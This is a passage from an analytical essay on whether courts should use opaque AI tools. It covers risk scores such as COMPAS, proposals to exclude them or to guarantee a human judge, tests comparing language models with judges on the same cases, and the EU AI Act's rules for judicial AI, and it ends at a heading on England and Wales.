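Supporters of exclusion doubt that an official can use an opaque tool and still exercise proper judgment. Moore and colleagues argue that a judge cannot fairly weigh a recommendation if she has no idea how the system generates it. Suppose a defendant has a risk score of 8 and a file showing three missed court dates. The judge should consider the missed dates separately only if the score doesn't already reflect them, because otherwise she would count them twice. She cannot tell whether it does unless she knows what goes into the score. The lawyers have the same difficulty, since their job is to tell her about facts that the tool leaves out.

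In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consult COMPAS provided that the score did not determine the sentence and came with written warnings. Rane objects that using a tool with known problems is pointless if the score makes no difference, and that the defendant should be able to scrutinise the score if it does. A score that changes nothing can still have a point, since a judge can reasonably want confirmation of a conclusion she would have reached anyway. But a score that might change the sentence in a close case is hard to defend on the court's terms. One of the warnings is that the vendor has not disclosed how it weighs the factors. This gives a judge reason to be careful, but she cannot tell from it whether the score is likely to be too high or too low.

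Testimony from a human expert may not help much either. In testimony included in U.S. Courts' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026), Roth pointed out that many experts understand their software only in general terms. She quoted an FBI examiner who said that extracting data from a phone takes about five minutes of instruction and that "the software does all the work". Cross-examining such a witness would show whether they used the program correctly, but not whether the program works. Kaitlyn Stone, a lawyer who wrote to the same hearing, had more confidence in experts and argued that courts should rarely, if ever, admit a machine's opinion without an expert who adopts it and can defend it under questioning.

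### Which courts and which tools

Similar arguments against opaque systems can lead to quite different rules, and some proposals call for a presumption rather than a ban. In *The Right to a Glass Box*, Garrett and Rudin (2024) propose a presumption that AI used in criminal cases must be interpretable, with the government required to justify any exception.

| Proposal | Main basis | Where it applies | What happens to an opaque system |
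|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | Procedural fairness | Criminal justice, from bail to parole | Courts do not use it |
| Garrett and Rudin | Fair trial rights | All criminal cases | Courts exclude it unless the government has strong evidence for an exception |
| Roth | Confrontation | Evidence against a criminal defendant | Courts can admit it if the defense can meaningfully attack its credibility |
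| Rane | Due process | Government decisions on life, liberty or property, including welfare benefits | Officials do not use it to make the decision |
| Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, draft Rule 707 | Reliability | AI evidence without an expert witness, in civil and criminal trials | Courts usually exclude it, unless validation shows a low error rate |

The confrontation right does not cover disputes between landlords and tenants, and these disputes are not Moore and colleagues' main concern. Rane's argument could extend to them, since a court that orders a tenant to pay is taking the tenant's property, though Rane's case studies concern a state agency and a criminal court. The UNSW exclusion applies to all courts but rules out fewer systems, because an audit counts as a form of explanation under it.

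It is less clear whether exclusion would stop a judge from summarising evidence with a language model. Moore and colleagues say that any AI system in criminal justice must be transparent, and no large language model meets their definition. Read strictly, this requirement might also rule out the transcription software that Victoria's courts have tried. Yet Moore and colleagues see little cause for concern in notetaking, and they welcome AI that analyses evidence and legal documents faster than people can.

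The most workable reading would exclude only output that contributes to a decision about someone's rights. The confrontation argument supports drawing the line there. If a summary helps the judge navigate a witness statement, the statement is still the evidence and the defendant can challenge it. If she reads the summary instead, the model has selected what she knows of the case, and nobody can question it about what it left out. But whether the software was acceptable would then depend on what the judge did in her chambers, where no litigant could see, so on this point an exclusion rule is no easier to enforce than one that depends on context.

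### What exclusion would cost

Critics object that exclusion sacrifices accuracy and speed. Bliss and colleagues accept that an opaque system might be worth using in a field where it is much more accurate than simpler ones. They deny that crime prediction is such a field, since the PSA performs about as well as COMPAS. Their case therefore depends partly on current evidence. If an opaque tool predicted reoffending far better, they would have to rely on the principle that a defendant is entitled to understand why he is in custody, however good the forecast.

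Courts cannot replace a language model with a points table when the task is to summarise 3,000 pages of evidence. Excluding language models would therefore lose time, and delay harms litigants, above all defendants in custody awaiting trial. Moore and colleagues answer that society should not throw away accountability and fairness in pursuit of technological improvements. This argument is persuasive for risk scores, since judges set bail for centuries without them, but less so for a summary that the judge can check against the documents.

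Excluding forensic software may leave a court with no usable DNA evidence, because, as Roth notes, laboratories often use it on DNA mixtures that human analysts find hard to interpret. Sometimes that evidence would help the defendant. The confrontation right belongs to the accused, so a rule based on it would restrict only the prosecution. Moore and colleagues' wording, taken literally, would bar both sides, including a prisoner whose best evidence of innocence came from secret software.

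## The view that AI should not decide cases even if it can explain itself

If engineers built a system that could accurately state which factors produced each of its rulings, and published everything about how it worked, the objections based on confrontation and due process would lose most of their force. Some judges and scholars would still oppose letting it decide cases, because they think judging is a task for people, however well a machine can explain itself.

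This position avoids the charge that it holds AI to a standard human judges do not meet. Cox (2026) argues that human judges do not give the kind of explanation that critics demand of machines, so arguments from explanation "do not count in favor of human judges". If Cox is right, anyone who prefers a human judge has to say what else the human contributes that would still matter if AI improved. *The AI fear keeping a Chief Justice up at night* (Neilson, 2026) reports that Peter Quinlan, Chief Justice of Western Australia, worries that AI may one day give fairer and more predictable outcomes than judges do. He suggested that such a system would still lack qualia, the experience of being conscious, and that law without it could become "inhuman".

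### The Victorian commission's proposed ban

The Victorian Law Reform Commission proposes a ban under which judges "must not delegate their decision-making authority to AI". Judges could use AI for support, but would still have to consider the evidence and submissions themselves to form reasons and decide the case. The commission found universal support for a ban among those it consulted. Some objected to AI decisions only for now or the foreseeable future, but most thought the ethical concerns would remain even if the technology developed.

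The commission's grounds divide in a similar way. Developers may reduce the errors, invented cases and bias of current systems. But the commission also fears that judges who rely on AI will lose skills, and that the companies behind the tools will gain influence over courts. Those dangers could grow as the tools improve. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), Thomas A. Smith, a law professor at the University of San Diego, accepts that it is often rational to defer to a machine whose advice is reliably better than one's own judgment. But he argues that people who defer throughout a career, in institutions that ask for a justification only from those who depart from the advice, may lose the ability to control the machine, even though each decision to defer was sound.

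Other objections concern the process of judging. Stephen Gageler, Chief Justice of Australia, has said that a language model could produce something that looks like a well-reasoned High Court judgment. Bennett Moses, whom the commission quotes, distinguishes such simulation from exercising judgment. The commission also cites Tania Sourdin and Richard Cornes, who emphasise that human judges reason partly unconsciously and doubt that an AI judge would replicate this. Their argument is hard to reconcile with complaints about black boxes, since nobody can inspect a judge's unconscious reasoning either.

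The commission is open to automating small civil claims later, which is hard to reconcile with its view that every judicial decision must ultimately be attributable to a person. Better software cannot meet that requirement, so either a person would have to take responsibility for each automated result, or the commission objects only to using today's AI in small claims.

### The right to a human judge

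The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights entitles people to a hearing before a competent, independent and impartial tribunal, and the UN Human Rights Committee treats that right as absolute. *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (Satterthwaite, 2025), a report to the UN General Assembly by the Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, concludes that the right requires access to a human judge. If Satterthwaite is right, a state could not deny people a human judge to save money, however much it saved. But reading "tribunal" to require a human judge is her interpretation, and she supports it mainly with the views of judges she consulted.

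Those judges agreed that AI must never replace a human in making final decisions, though for different reasons. Some thought family cases need human understanding. Others said that AI cannot reason and so cannot give a reasoned decision. A third group held that a criminal defendant keeps his dignity only if a human decides whether he is guilty. Better AI might address the first two concerns but not the third.

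"Access to" a human judge is ambiguous, because a state might claim to provide it by automating the first decision and letting the loser take the case to a human afterwards. Satterthwaite says litigants should not have to give up human adjudication even in small claims, since someone may depend heavily on a small sum. She also lists automated decisions on air passenger complaints, supervised by a human judge, among AI's possible benefits, but does not say how closely the judge would have to supervise them.

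Satterthwaite is stricter on risk assessment than the supporters of exclusion. Moore and colleagues could accept a published points table, but she recommends that predictive analytics never be a basis for detention, which would rule out even a tool with a published formula.

### Why the judge should be a person

One argument is that someone must answer for each judgment. Kyrou (2026), a judge who heads Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal, relies on the oath of office, in which judges swear to "do right to all manner of people according to law". He thinks a judge who shared the decision with an AI application would act inconsistently with that oath. A government could make a minister or a company answer for an AI judge instead, but they would be answering for a product rather than a particular verdict. A minister who did answer for particular verdicts would have a reason to interfere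 in them.

According to Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), the Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira argues that the reasons a court gives are part of what makes its decision a judicial act, though people often treat them as an added safeguard. On his view, a court therefore has authority to bind the parties only if a human judge has written a justification specific to their case and can defend it. He says an AI system cannot provide such a justification because its outputs are correlations, however accurate they are on average.

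That last step is doubtful. A language model can write a justification that deals with the particular facts. Reasons need not describe what caused a decision, so the text's statistical origin does not make it a bad justification. De Oliveira's demand for a human author is harder to dismiss. A judge who signs her reasons commits herself to them, and lawyers can hold her to them in the next case. But juries are a difficulty for him because they convict people without giving reasons. He could say that juries have a separate democratic basis, but then some of the authority he traces to reasons would come from human participation.

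Another argument is that the law needs people to develop it. The commission fears that AI would repeat past decisions and stop the common law from responding to changing values. Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026) describes three kinds of case that Eric Alston and William Lehr say require more than computation. In the first, the facts are of a kind the law did not anticipate. In the second, the legal standard is too imprecise to settle the result even when the facts are clear. In the third, the judge has to weigh considerations that have no common measure. All three force the judge to engage with disputed human values. In the UNSW article, Bennett Moses gives the example of *Mabo*, the 1992 case in which the High Court of Australia recognised native title.

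A language model can write an argument for overturning a precedent if asked, so it is too simple to say that AI can only repeat old law. The better version of the argument is that a judge who belongs to a community has a stronger claim than software trained by a company to decide that the community's values have changed.

Finally, the public has given judicial power to judges, not to tools. Appleby (2026), in *Returning to the Human Judge in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, calls judges "key constitutional actors", a status that no software has. A parliament could try to give software that status by statute, so supporters of this view also need to show why it should not. Pakistan's Supreme Court offered a reason in 2025, when it said that the legitimacy of justice comes from the belief that "a fellow human has truly listened".

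In Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, Lord Sumption, a retired UK Supreme Court justice, similarly predicts that people will be less willing to accept an adverse decision if it seems to come from a machine. But attitudes may change, and if acceptance were all that mattered, a court could secure it by hiding its use of AI. Sumption rules that out by insisting that courts be transparent.

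He also argues that judges need empathy with people's "failings and their follies", and that a judge's impressions and moral and emotional responses matter. This argument doesn't depend on public opinion, but a judge's impressions can also be prejudices. Satterthwaite describes a project in Pakistan that is building AI to help judges resist patriarchal norms in domestic violence cases. Sumption could welcome such a tool as long as the judge still decided the case, so it is important to know when a tool has begun to decide cases itself.

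### Is the line between support and decision stable?

Bennett Moses thinks the distinction is "less a binary than a scale" of decreasing human involvement. Satterthwaite calls the line extremely difficult to draw, because a summary that plays down some evidence may lead the judge to disregard it. Even editing can cross the line. If a tool changes "the tenant could have paid" to "the tenant chose not to pay", it makes the sentence clearer but also adds a finding of fact. Kyrou, who does not knowingly use AI, raises the same danger and notes that Australia's *Guide to Judicial Conduct* permits "supportive uses" without defining them.

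People who think a human must decide cases disagree about what else the human must do. Victoria's information commissioner would ban AI even from providing material that a judge uses to reach a decision. John Kralik, a retired Los Angeles judge, allows AI as a tool but argues in *The thinking judge cannot be automated* (2026) that judges should do the central reading and writing themselves. In *Keep humans on the bench*, he recounts being startled to read that some judges were already testing a program called Learned Hand to help them write rulings.

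| Who draws the line | What judges could use AI for | What they could not |
|---|---|---|
| Victorian Law Reform Commission | Research, chronologies, summaries, grammar | Predicting outcomes, checking and commenting on drafts, writing entire judgments |
| Victoria's information commissioner | Work that does not feed into a decision | Decisions, and material for reaching them |
| De Oliveira | Support, while a human's reasons remain the operative legal act | Anything that replaces those reasons |
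| Sumption | Summarising and managing large volumes of material | Taking the judge's place |
| Kralik | Help around the judge's own work | Reading key evidence, assessing credibility, writing the essential parts |

The commission suggests that the ban would cover AI assistants that comment on a judge's draft, but not AI that summarises material for her beforehand. This distinction is questionable, because a summary could shape the outcome more than comments on a draft. It may affect which facts she ever considers, whereas by the time she has a draft, she has formed a view and can reject a bad comment.

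De Oliveira's test works well for an AI-written judgment but less well for AI summaries, since a judge might write all of her reasons herself while relying on a summary that left out half of one side's case. Kralik's rule addresses this by requiring the judge to read the key evidence herself, though someone still has to decide which evidence is key.

The parties will often be unable to tell whether a judge used AI only for support or let it decide the case, because the commission would not require her to disclose supportive uses. Sumption wants courts to be open about any use of AI.

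### Does this view rely on the accountability exception?

For decisions themselves, it does not, because its supporters want a human to decide even when the explanation is perfect.

For support tools, the commission comes close to adopting the exception. Its ban would still allow a judge to summarise documents with a language model that nobody can explain. The commission relies on the judge to verify all outputs and remain responsible for the decision, and on a separate assessment of the tool's risks before the court adopts it. Satterthwaite doubts that verification is a sufficient safeguard, because a judge cannot look inside a black box to see whether flawed data affected the result, and if she repeats the tool's work by hand, she loses the time it was meant to save. This objection does not hold for every task, since checking that a cited case exists is quicker than finding it. But it is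 serious for summaries, because a judge can discover an omission only by going back to the documents.

Kralik's version relies on the exception much less. A judge who has worked out her own reasons from the evidence doesn't need to understand the software, but she also saves less time. Supporters of a human judge therefore probably can't both keep a firm limit on AI's role and save a lot of time with opaque tools. If judges tend to follow a tool's suggestions, even the commission's intermediate position will give them less control over decisions than its ban implies.

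### The reply from delay and unmet need

Critics can reply that a right to a human judge is worth little to someone who cannot get a hearing. Satterthwaite reports that Brazil has more than 80 million cases awaiting judgment and that about a third of the world's prisoners are in pretrial detention. She accepts that some uses of AI may be worth their risks in such conditions, provided the public is consulted and courts consider simpler remedies first. Neilson (2026) reports in *‘Work with the grain’* that Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls, has urged Australian judges to embrace AI for the sake of access to justice and public confidence. Sumption also appeals to public confidence, but he expects the gains to disappoint ministers.

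Much of the need arises before a case reaches a judge. In a 2019 survey that Satterthwaite cites, 49 per cent of respondents had faced a legal problem in the previous two years, and fewer than a third of them had sought advice. A chatbot that tells a tenant he has a claim could help him without deciding his case. But if such tools succeed, more people will bring claims, and Satterthwaite warns that new ways to complain are futile where nobody has the capacity to resolve the complaints.

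AI can help courts handle more cases without deciding them, although the uses that save the most time may come close to deciding them. Brazil's VICTOR system takes a couple of seconds to assess whether a case is admissible, while a person takes 44 minutes on average. A finding of inadmissibility can end a case, so a judge who simply approves the system's classifications leaves most of the decision to the system.

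Courts could also let litigants choose between a quick automated decision and a human hearing. Many people with an unpaid wage claim would reasonably choose the automated decision. De Oliveira would have to reject this arrangement because no human would have written the reasons for the automated decision, and the litigant's consent would not give later courts a judgment to follow. Litigants would also have little real choice if the human hearing were two years away, so the court would still need enough judges to hear cases promptly.

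## The view that tested results matter more than explanations

A worker who chooses an automated decision on her unpaid wages will want to know that it is likely to be right. Supporters of this view think test results can show this even if nobody can explain how the tool works. Doctors prescribe some medicines because trials have shown that they work, although researchers do not fully understand why. A court could similarly test a tool on many cases, compare its mistakes with those judges make on the same cases, and adopt it if it did better. If the tool did better but the court refused to use it because nobody could explain it, more people would lose cases they should have won.

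This argument works only if the tests cover the kind of case the tool will handle and someone other than the vendor runs them. Courts hardly ever test how accurately or consistently their judges decide, so a tool that passed would have evidence behind it that individual judges lack.

### The double-standard argument

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) argues that human decisions are opaque too. Someone judging whether a prisoner will reoffend relies heavily on hunches and first impressions, many of them unconscious. People are also often mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards.

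Zerilli and colleagues use a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to ask what kind of explanation people normally accept from each other. One could explain a judge's refusal of bail by the chemistry of her brain, by how the parts of her brain work together, or by what she believed and wanted. For example, she might have believed that the defendant would flee and wanted him to stand trial. The law requires only this last kind. They conclude that it should require the same kind from AI, and not an account of the system's "innards".

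Zerilli and colleagues mainly argue against a 2018 report by a House of Lords committee. The committee called it unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. It also wanted regulators to be able to insist on more transparent systems, even if they were less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues object that this would keep the most capable tools out of the fields that could gain most from them. They add that bias may be easier to remove from software than from people, whose prejudices are tied to emotion and often persist despite contrary evidence.

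Their conclusion is narrower than the view it is often used to support. They favour a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions and accept that nobody can appeal a decision without knowing its basis. So their argument counts against Moore and colleagues' demand for a system's mathematical and logical methods, but it does not justify giving a defendant a score with no explanation.

An experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn provides good evidence that judges' reasons can conceal what influenced their decisions. Posner and Saran (2026) describe the experiment in *Judge AI* and repeat it with a language model. In the original, 31 US federal judges each decided an appeal based on a real war crimes case. Some read about a remorseful defendant who had worked for reconciliation after the war, and others about one who had ridiculed the tribunal. Spamann and Klöhn also varied whether the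 precedent supported the conviction. The judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant, while the precedent had no significant effect. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, and three gave reasons that pointed to the opposite result.

The sample was small, and a judge could arguably treat remorse as evidence of what the defendant had intended. But the experiment still supports the claim that the reasons a judge gives may not accurately explain the decision. It does not settle whether machines should meet the same standard as people. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that machines should sometimes meet a higher standard.

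### Judging an AI judge by its opinions

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, proposes a test for AI judges that does not depend on how they work. He thinks people should in principle accept software as a judge if it regularly wins opinion-writing competitions against human judges and its operators can protect it against hacking. It would not matter that its opinions did not come from human judgment.

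The evaluators in such a competition would need to agree only on which opinion was more persuasive, not on the right answer to the case. The winner would also have given reasons that the parties could challenge on appeal, although it would not have explained what produced those reasons.

The test's weakness is that a persuasive opinion can be wrong. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models attempted the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears public procurement disputes. Their answers averaged 72 per cent for factual correctness but less than 40 per cent for legal reasoning. Judges who reviewed them warned that such work "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Newer models would probably do better, but the warning still applies to Volokh's competition. Evaluators would need the case file and time to read it, because they could not tell from the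 opinions alone that one had misstated the evidence.

A Stanford study came fairly close to such a competition, though with law professors instead of judges. Sixteen professors answered 40 questions on contract law, then compared answers without knowing which were AI-generated. They preferred the AI's answer in 75 per cent of nearly 3,000 comparisons (Toohey, 2026, *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*). They also flagged the AI's answers as potentially misleading or harmful far less often (Scottish Legal News, *Invitation to cheat*). But explaining contract law to a student is easier than deciding a contract case, in which the judge must also work out what happened.

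### The bail study

Before language models, supporters of this view relied mostly on studies of predictions about defendants. In the best-known study, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on past bail cases in New York City to predict which defendants would miss court, and asked whether it would have made better decisions than the judges. The model combined many decision trees, so nobody could have worked out a prediction by hand.

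Comparing the model's decisions with a judge's is difficult because nobody knows whether a defendant the judge jailed would have come back to court if released. Kleinberg and colleagues relied on the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. They began with the people whom lenient judges had released and had the model pick out the riskiest of them to jail, until it was jailing as many people as a stricter judge. Because all of these people had in fact gone free, the records showed who had missed court, and the researchers could compare the model's choices with the stricter judge's.

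In one simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues found that using the model could reduce missed court dates, which they count as crime, by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people. Alternatively, it could reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in missed dates. They found that such gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities.

These results are simulated, and no defendant was released on the model's advice. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a US government digest of the study, notes that for simplicity the study considered only release or detention, and not whether to set bail or how much. The simulation therefore left out the option of setting bail at a sum the judge expects the defendant to be able to pay. Judges may also have legitimate aims other than getting defendants to court, which Kleinberg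 and colleagues recognised and tried to allow for.

Later work on New York supports a more modest claim. According to Courthouse News, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20 per cent of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This suggests that a court should first find out which judges a tool would improve on. The study also does not show that the tool has to be opaque. Bliss and colleagues say the PSA, a published points table, does nearly as well as COMPAS. If such a table did nearly as well as an opaque tool, a court could have most of the benefit and the explanation too.

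### Language models and judges on the same cases

Posner and Saran gave the war crimes appeal to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and ran each of the four versions of the case 25 times. The model followed precedent much more than the judges did, and sympathy did not significantly affect its decisions. When precedent supported convicting the sympathetic defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while the judges did so 40 per cent of the time. Posner and Saran also told the model that real judges take sympathy into account and that it should too, but this did not produce a sympathy effect. One weakness is that the trial judgment and the precedent were too long for GPT-4o, so it worked from its own summaries of them.

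Because a war crimes appeal is unusual work for a judge, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a more ordinary dispute that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had put to 61 federal judges. A woman was badly injured in a car that her friend was driving, and the court valued her pain and suffering at $750,000. The judge had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska had no cap. Some judges sat in Wyoming, which has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. Others sat in South Dakota, which has a looser standard that applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experiment treated this as the state where the people involved lived.

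GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, and the judges did so 52 per cent of the time. But Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota standard has only one right answer, since it lets a court weigh several connections with each state. The Wyoming rule is much less open to argument. The judges averaged about 77 per cent across the four Wyoming versions of the case, against about 45 per cent for South Dakota. So GPT-5 still did better where the law was clear, but its lead there was about 23 percentage points, compared with 48 overall. The judges also had only 50 minutes and no clerks.

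The judges may sometimes have departed from the law deliberately. They applied the Kansas cap in 31 per cent of cases, although the law called for it in 46 per cent, perhaps because they thought it unjust to a badly injured woman. The Kansas Supreme Court struck the cap down in 2019, after the experiment, because it violated the right to a jury trial. Whether GPT-5 was the better judge therefore depends partly on whether judges should ever bend a rule to avoid an injustice. In the war crimes experiment, the model's decisions resembled those of law students. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, describes an April 2026 lecture in which Posner pointed this out and asked whether anyone would want law students as judges.

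The results also varied widely between models. Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score, and GPT-4o scored 90 per cent. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released after GPT-4o, scored only 50 per cent because it chose the state where the parties lived even when Wyoming's rule required a different choice. A court cannot assume that a good result for one version of a tool will hold for the next, so it would have to repeat its tests whenever the vendor changed the model.

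### Testing without an agreed right answer

Testers can eventually compare a bail prediction with what happened, at least for defendants who go free, but a ruling on what a contract means has no later outcome to compare it with. Where experienced judges would disagree about the result, testers cannot simply count correct answers, though they can still check many other things about the system.

| What to test | How | Is an agreed right answer necessary? |
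|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on settled law | Use cases in which a clear rule dictates the result | Yes |
| Response to relevant facts | Change a fact that should alter the result, such as the place of the accident under Wyoming's rule | Yes, on what the change should do |
| Indifference to irrelevant facts | Change a party's name, job or likeability | No, only agreement that the fact is irrelevant |
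| Consistency | Repeat the same case and reword it | No |
| Response to advocacy | Keep the facts and law the same but vary how well each side argues | No, but testers must decide how much influence is proper |
| Quality of reasons in open cases | Have judges who know the file compare opinions blind | No |

How a model responds to advocacy is easy to overlook. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) puts identical cases to 20 model set-ups acting as judges, to study how far they can be persuaded. If a skilful lawyer can change a model's decision when the facts and law are the same, richer litigants will tend to win. But a hearing would be pointless if no argument could persuade the model, so some persuadability is desirable.

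For open cases, a tester might ask whether a result falls within the range that most judges would accept. This would catch wild errors but would reward conformity. In 1991, such a test would probably have marked as a mistake the result that the High Court of Australia reached a year later in *Mabo*. Testers could also count reversals on appeal, but losing parties appeal only some decisions, and the count would leave out litigants who cannot afford to appeal.

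### Why one correct answer is not enough

Most tests report how often a model is right on a single try, which can hide inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for most people. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on one try. The questions came in sets of four that required the same reasoning but differed in details such as names or the order of clauses. On a stricter measure, which requires a model to answer all four versions correctly on four tries each, the top five averaged only 86 per cent.

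A model that has to be right 16 times in a row, with an independent 97 per cent chance each time, would succeed only about 61 per cent of the time. The models did better than this because their errors clustered on particular questions. When one of the 12 best models made errors in a set, they were usually all on one of the four versions.

This is a problem for a court because it should treat like cases alike. Suppose four tenants withhold rent over the same kind of leaking roof, and their statements differ only in names and the order of events. A tool that gets three of the cases right and the fourth wrong has respectable average accuracy, but the fourth tenant has lost because of how his statement was worded. If the tool gives different answers on different days, he has lost by chance. A judge who was too hard on all four would be less accurate but would treat them equally.

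The exam contained no legal tasks, and the figures probably overstate the problem for legal text, because about 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved misreading images. On sets without images, the nine best models scored between 83 and 97 per cent on the strict measure. People working without tools answered about 91 per cent of the original questions correctly, but Kelly and colleagues did not test whether the same people would give the same answers again. They found that people and models tend to struggle with different kinds of question, so a judge who checks a tool where a colleague would be likely to make mistakes may miss the tool's mistakes.

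Legal studies have found inconsistency too. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model twice listed the legal issues in the same set of court judgments. It found 78 the first time and 83 the second, but only 63 appeared on both lists, even though the researchers had set the model's randomness to zero. Posner and Saran cite an experiment by Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme in which some models gave inconsistent answers about who should win in up to half of the disputes. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) urges caution about using models to interpret legal language because their answers change with the wording of the question.

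GPT-5's 200 identical successes show that a model can be consistent, at least on one well-argued legal question. The judges who received the same papers often reached opposite results. A court that replaced many judges with one such model might treat similar cases more consistently, but it would need to test the model on the kinds of cases it hears to find out.

### What a judge's reasons do even when they are not the real cause

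The main reply to the double-standard argument is that a judge's stated reasons bind her even if, as is often the case, they are not what moved her. In the war crimes case, the legal issue was whether a person who aids an army is guilty only if he specifically directed his help towards the army's crimes. Suppose a judge acquits the remorseful defendant out of sympathy but writes that the law requires specific direction. The prosecution can appeal on the ground that the law has no such requirement. If the next defendant ridicules the court, his lawyer can quote her ruling, and she will have to apply it to him as well or explain why his case is different. A bare risk score gives the parties no stated reasons to challenge on appeal or quote in a later case.

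Supporters of testing can answer that an appeal court would still not notice the judge's sympathy, because her opinion would contain a respectable legal argument. Spamann and Klöhn discovered the effect only by giving similar judges different defendants, which no appeal court can do. That is a good argument for testing judges as well as machines. But tests find patterns across many cases, while an appeal concerns a single case. If a risk tool has counted another man's missed court date against a defendant, its excellent record with 100,000 other people will not help the defendant find the mistake or help a higher court correct it.

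The reply is weaker against a language model that writes full opinions, because a court could publish them, allow appeals and treat them as precedents. Posner thinks it is unclear whether the reasons a model gives are what produced its decisions, but on this argument the same is true of judges and need not rule out using the model. It is harder to make the model follow its earlier opinions. A judge is expected to know her past rulings and justify any departure from them, but a language model may not take its own into account unless someone supplies them, and its replacement may read them differently. Before treating such opinions as binding, a court would therefore have to test whether the model followed its own precedents, including those written by an earlier version.

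## What court rules and legislation now require

Courts and legislators have begun to write rules for judicial AI. Most of these rules specify who makes the decision but not how well anyone must understand the tool. The European Union's AI Act also puts duties on the companies that supply the tools, but those duties do not apply yet.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, an EU regulation from 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. It classes a judicial tool as high-risk if it is meant to help a court research or interpret the facts or the law, or apply the law to a case. Recital 61, a paragraph of the Act's preamble, justifies this by the risks of bias, error and opacity. It excludes purely administrative work, such as anonymising judgments, from the high-risk category and requires a human to make the final decision. The Act therefore regulates opaque judicial tools rather than banning them, which puts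 it closest to the view that the need for explanation depends on the use.

A judge's supervision does not take a tool out of the high-risk class. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, only the system's intended purpose counts under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). For example, the Commission considers a system that drafts small-claims decisions, or payment orders for undisputed debts, high-risk because it comes so close to the decision. A court therefore cannot use the accountability exception to escape the Act, however fully a judge answers for the drafts. The guidelines are not binding, and as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But national regulators will probably follow the guidelines.

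Article 6(3) exempts a tool that poses no significant risk of harm. Among other things, the tool must not materially influence the outcome of a decision. It can qualify in any of four ways.

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type.
- It improves work that a human has already finished, such as the style of a written judgment.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human's assessment unless a human properly reviews the matter.
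- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing or translating the file.

Summaries of evidence are the hardest to classify. A summary looks preparatory because the judge reads it before deciding, but an omission can change the outcome. The provider, the company that supplies the tool, makes the initial assessment and has an interest in calling the summary preparatory. Even style editing could fall outside the exemption if it changed a finding of fact.

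The exemption never applies to a high-risk system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate characteristics such as their behaviour or reliability. A tool that scores defendants for a judge profiles them, so it would probably be high-risk even if the score were only one of many factors the judge considered.

Makers of general-purpose chatbots do not usually intend them for judging, but under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A court that set up an ordinary chatbot to apply tenancy law to case files might therefore have to document and test a model it did not build. This should discourage courts from improvising with chatbots, if they know about the rule.

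### What the Act would give judges and litigants

Most of the explanations the Act requires go to the court. Under Article 13, the provider must make a high-risk system transparent enough for the court to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider must also supply instructions that cover matters including accuracy and known risks. The instructions must describe features that help explain an output only "where applicable", so some high-risk systems may have no such features.

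Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits and override its output, and must stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the court to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A judge has the authority, but not necessarily the competence or training.

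Litigants get less information. Suppose a court in an EU country keeps the defendant with the score of 8 in custody, partly because of the score. The court would have to tell him that it had used the tool. Under Article 86, he could ask the court for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the tool's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. If the court replied that the score had influenced its decision and reflected three missed court dates, he could discover that one of them was another man's.

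But Article 86 does not expressly entitle him to know how the tool turned his record into an 8. The court could argue that its ordinary reasons, plus a sentence about the score, were enough. He could answer that explaining the tool's role means little if nobody can say why it rated him as it did. His argument seems stronger where the score changed the outcome, but the wording allows both readings.

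The right also covers only decisions based on a high-risk system's output. A judge who used a summary to find her way around the evidence, then read it all herself, could say she had not based her decision on the summary. She might be mistaken about its influence, and the tenant would have no easy way to prove that she was. He could complain to a regulator about a breach of the Act, but the Act does not entitle him to a new decision by another judge. EU data protection law provides some separate rights to human intervention.

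None of this helps a litigant today. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the main duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, which include judicial tools. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk classification, so in practice litigants will probably have to wait for that too.

### England and Wales

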